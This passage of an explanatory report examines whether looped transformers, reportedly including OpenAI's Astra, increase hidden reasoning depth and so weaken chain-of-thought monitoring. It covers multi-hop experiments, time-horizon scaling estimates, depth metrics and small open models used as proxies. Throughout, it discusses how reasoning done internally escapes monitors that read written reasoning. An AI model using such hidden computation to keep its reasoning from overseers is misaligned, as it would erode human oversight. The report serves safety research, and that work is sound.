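The Information's report caused alarm. Hashim quotes Greenblatt, whose multi-hop tests appear earlier, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Other researchers argue that only depth matters. A 32-layer model that runs twice and a 64-layer model that runs once have equally long chains of unreadable computation. The looped model may even be easier to monitor, because shared weights restrict what it can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal observe that an ordinary transformer of the same width and depth can compute anything the looped one can, which supports this view.

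However, monitoring depends on what reasoning a model learns to do without writing it down, and this can differ between models of equal depth. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, looped networks could use a fact they had seen only in isolation as the second step of a chain, which ordinary networks could almost never do. So a looped model may chain more facts internally than an ordinary model of equal depth. It is unclear how much this matters at the frontier, because large models may already store well-known facts in several layers.

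Loops may also give monitors more to read. Huginn's states are fairly easy to read as words, and one user of the larger Ouro model reported informally that the predicted token was the same after every loop more than 95 percent of the time. A monitor could concentrate on the few tokens where the prediction changed, but it would not learn from the change alone why it happened, and the user found that many changes only affected phrasing. This readability probably depends on how the two models were trained. A frontier model that always runs two loops might have no readable state between them.

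The comparison at equal depth may also not match the choice a developer faces. Looping doubles the hidden depth if OpenAI would otherwise have built an ordinary model with the same number of stored layers, but leaves it unchanged if the alternative was an ordinary model with twice as many.

Kahn found that several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra than by the precedent it set, because other companies might adopt looping and extend it. An ordinary model's depth is fixed when training begins, and every added layer slows training. But a developer could train a looped model mostly with few loops and then increase the number, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. Competitive pressure could therefore lead developers to exceed the low depth that Pachocki reported.

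Adding loops to an existing model is easy. *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026) describes how one developer looped the middle 16 layers of an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The title refers to his modification, not to Alibaba's original design. He left the model's weights unchanged and added a 22.8-megabyte adapter to handle the recurrence. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 48.3 to 66.7 percent. Scores on two years of the AIME mathematics competition rose by 6.7 and 3.3 points, or two problems and one problem out of 30. These gains are much larger than those Chen and colleagues obtained without training, but nobody else has reproduced them yet.

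Useful depth has been harder to increase than the number of loops. Parcae and Ouro gained little or nothing from running more loops than they were trained with. Even Huginn, which was trained at many depths, hardly improved on maths without written reasoning after its first eight loops. Running ten times as many loops would also take about ten times as much compute in the looped part of a model. The critics are right that a developer can raise the loop count quickly, but the evidence from open models suggests that the benefit would depend on further training, which a frontier developer could afford.

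There is also no agreed point at which depth becomes dangerous. One proposed definition treats a model as relying mainly on text if it performs fewer than 100,000 dependent operations between written tokens. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations, so the definition would allow about 250 passes, which its critics consider far too many. The count also varies with the method used. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound for a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters is 4,490 operations, more than ten times the figure for GPT-3. A ratio such as Pachocki's factor of two is useful only if both models' operations are counted the same way.

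*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the paper. She adds that the European Union's code of practice turns the paper's request for evaluation and reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

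### What twice the depth might buy

A widely discussed forum estimate tried to put a number on the danger. It starts from a study of 35 open-weight models, which found that the no-CoT time horizon doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. The number of doublings from twice the depth is

log 2 / log 1.3 ≈ 2.6

and 2^2.6 is about 6. Doubling the depth would therefore make the time horizon about six times as long. If a model could do 3.5-minute tasks without writing, as Greenblatt estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, one twice as deep could do 22-minute tasks.

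The estimate's author also calculated how much depth would make written reasoning unnecessary. In a graph from the same study, recent models' time horizons appeared to be seven or eight doublings longer with written reasoning than without it. At 1.3 times as many layers per doubling, eight doublings would take about 8.2 times as many layers (1.3⁸). By this reasoning, a model with eight times the effective depth could do silently almost everything it now does with written reasoning.

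This assumes that a loop counts as a full layer and that the extra layers caused the longer horizons. The same study found that the time horizon doubles with every 4.2-fold increase in parameters. Both figures come from the same models, which usually become deeper and wider together. If each new model in a series had 1.3 times the layers, 4.2 times the parameters and twice the time horizon of the one before, the data would fit both rules even if the extra layers contributed nothing. People involved in the study have cautioned that it has several confounders and that they are not confident in the exact number for layers.

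Looping adds depth without adding parameters, so the two rules give very different predictions for it. Under Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent for general text prediction, a block that runs twice is worth 2^0.46, or about 1.38, blocks. The table uses this value to compare the two rules for a model that runs all its layers twice, starting from a horizon of 3.5 minutes.

| Assumption about the second pass | Effect on time horizon | Starting from 3.5 minutes |
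|---|---|---|
| Worth a full set of new layers | 6.2 times | 22 minutes |
| Multiplies the number of layers by 1.38 | 2.3 times | 8 minutes |
| Multiplies the number of parameters by 1.38 | 1.17 times | 4 minutes |

The forum poster later withdrew the claim about eightfold depth for this reason and concluded that parameters were the better measure. By that measure, eight doublings would require 4.2⁸ (nearly 100,000) times as many parameters, and a few loops could supply only a small part of that increase.

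The parameter rule may underestimate how much loops help hidden reasoning, because its exponent comes from predicting text in general, and loops did better on some reasoning tasks, such as Kohli and colleagues' long chains of facts. Huginn's results, however, conflict with the layer rule. Going from 16 loops to 32 raises its effective depth from 68 layers to 132, which under that rule should have made its time horizon more than five times as long. Yet its score on maths problems without written reasoning barely changed. A frontier model might use its loops better than Huginn does, so how much each loop would add to its hidden reasoning remains unknown.

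Vegesna and Dahal suggest a way to measure how much depth a model really uses. They convert the hidden state after each layer l into a prediction qₗ and compare it with the final prediction p. Starting from the layer where the two differ most, they look for the first later layer at which

D(p‖qₗ) ≤ ε

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and ε is a small threshold. Only the layers up to that point count towards the model's computational depth. If the prediction in a looped model settled after its second loop, six more loops would add nothing to this measure. It shares the weakness of other methods that read states as words, since a model can do useful work that does not yet show in its prediction.

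### How a looped frontier model would change the comparison

If Astra loops, the test of response to depth becomes easier for a small looped model to pass. Until now, the small model's loops had to act like an ordinary model's layers for it to be a good proxy, and the evidence that they do is mixed. To be a good proxy for Astra, they would only need to act like Astra's loops. Ouro's decline after four loops is weak evidence about how an ordinary model would behave with more layers, but it would be a direct reason to ask whether Astra also gets worse beyond its training depth.

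Some of the mechanistic findings would also carry over more directly. Like the small looped networks, Astra could look up both facts of a chain in the same layers. It could also have the mismatch that Fu and colleagues found between the output of one loop and the input the next one needs. Researchers could use small open models to develop methods for reading and replacing the states between loops, and OpenAI could then try those methods on Astra.

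The comparison would still be limited by the number of loops. If Astra runs two to four loops, findings about fixed points after dozens of loops may not apply to it, nor may findings about puzzle solvers that revise an answer through hundreds of layers. Ouro and Nanbeige would then be better proxies than Huginn. If Astra instead repeats a small block many times, Huginn would be the better proxy. The comparison would also depend on whether Astra repeats its whole stack or only the middle layers.

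Even if Astra is looped, it would still differ from the small models in size and training. Huginn sometimes failed two-hop questions because it could not identify the intermediate answer, which a model that knows more would do more easily. Small networks trained on a single task may use their loops to work through a chain of steps in order, while a model trained on trillions of tokens may use them for many things at once. Frontier models also go through extensive reinforcement learning with written reasoning, which could change which reasoning they do in their loops. Coconut would gain the least as a proxy, because Astra reportedly repeats layers at the same position and does not add continuous thoughts.

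Even if Astra is looped, we would still need to explain how ordinary models reason, including how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin in two steps and why most large models have low accuracy on three-hop questions.
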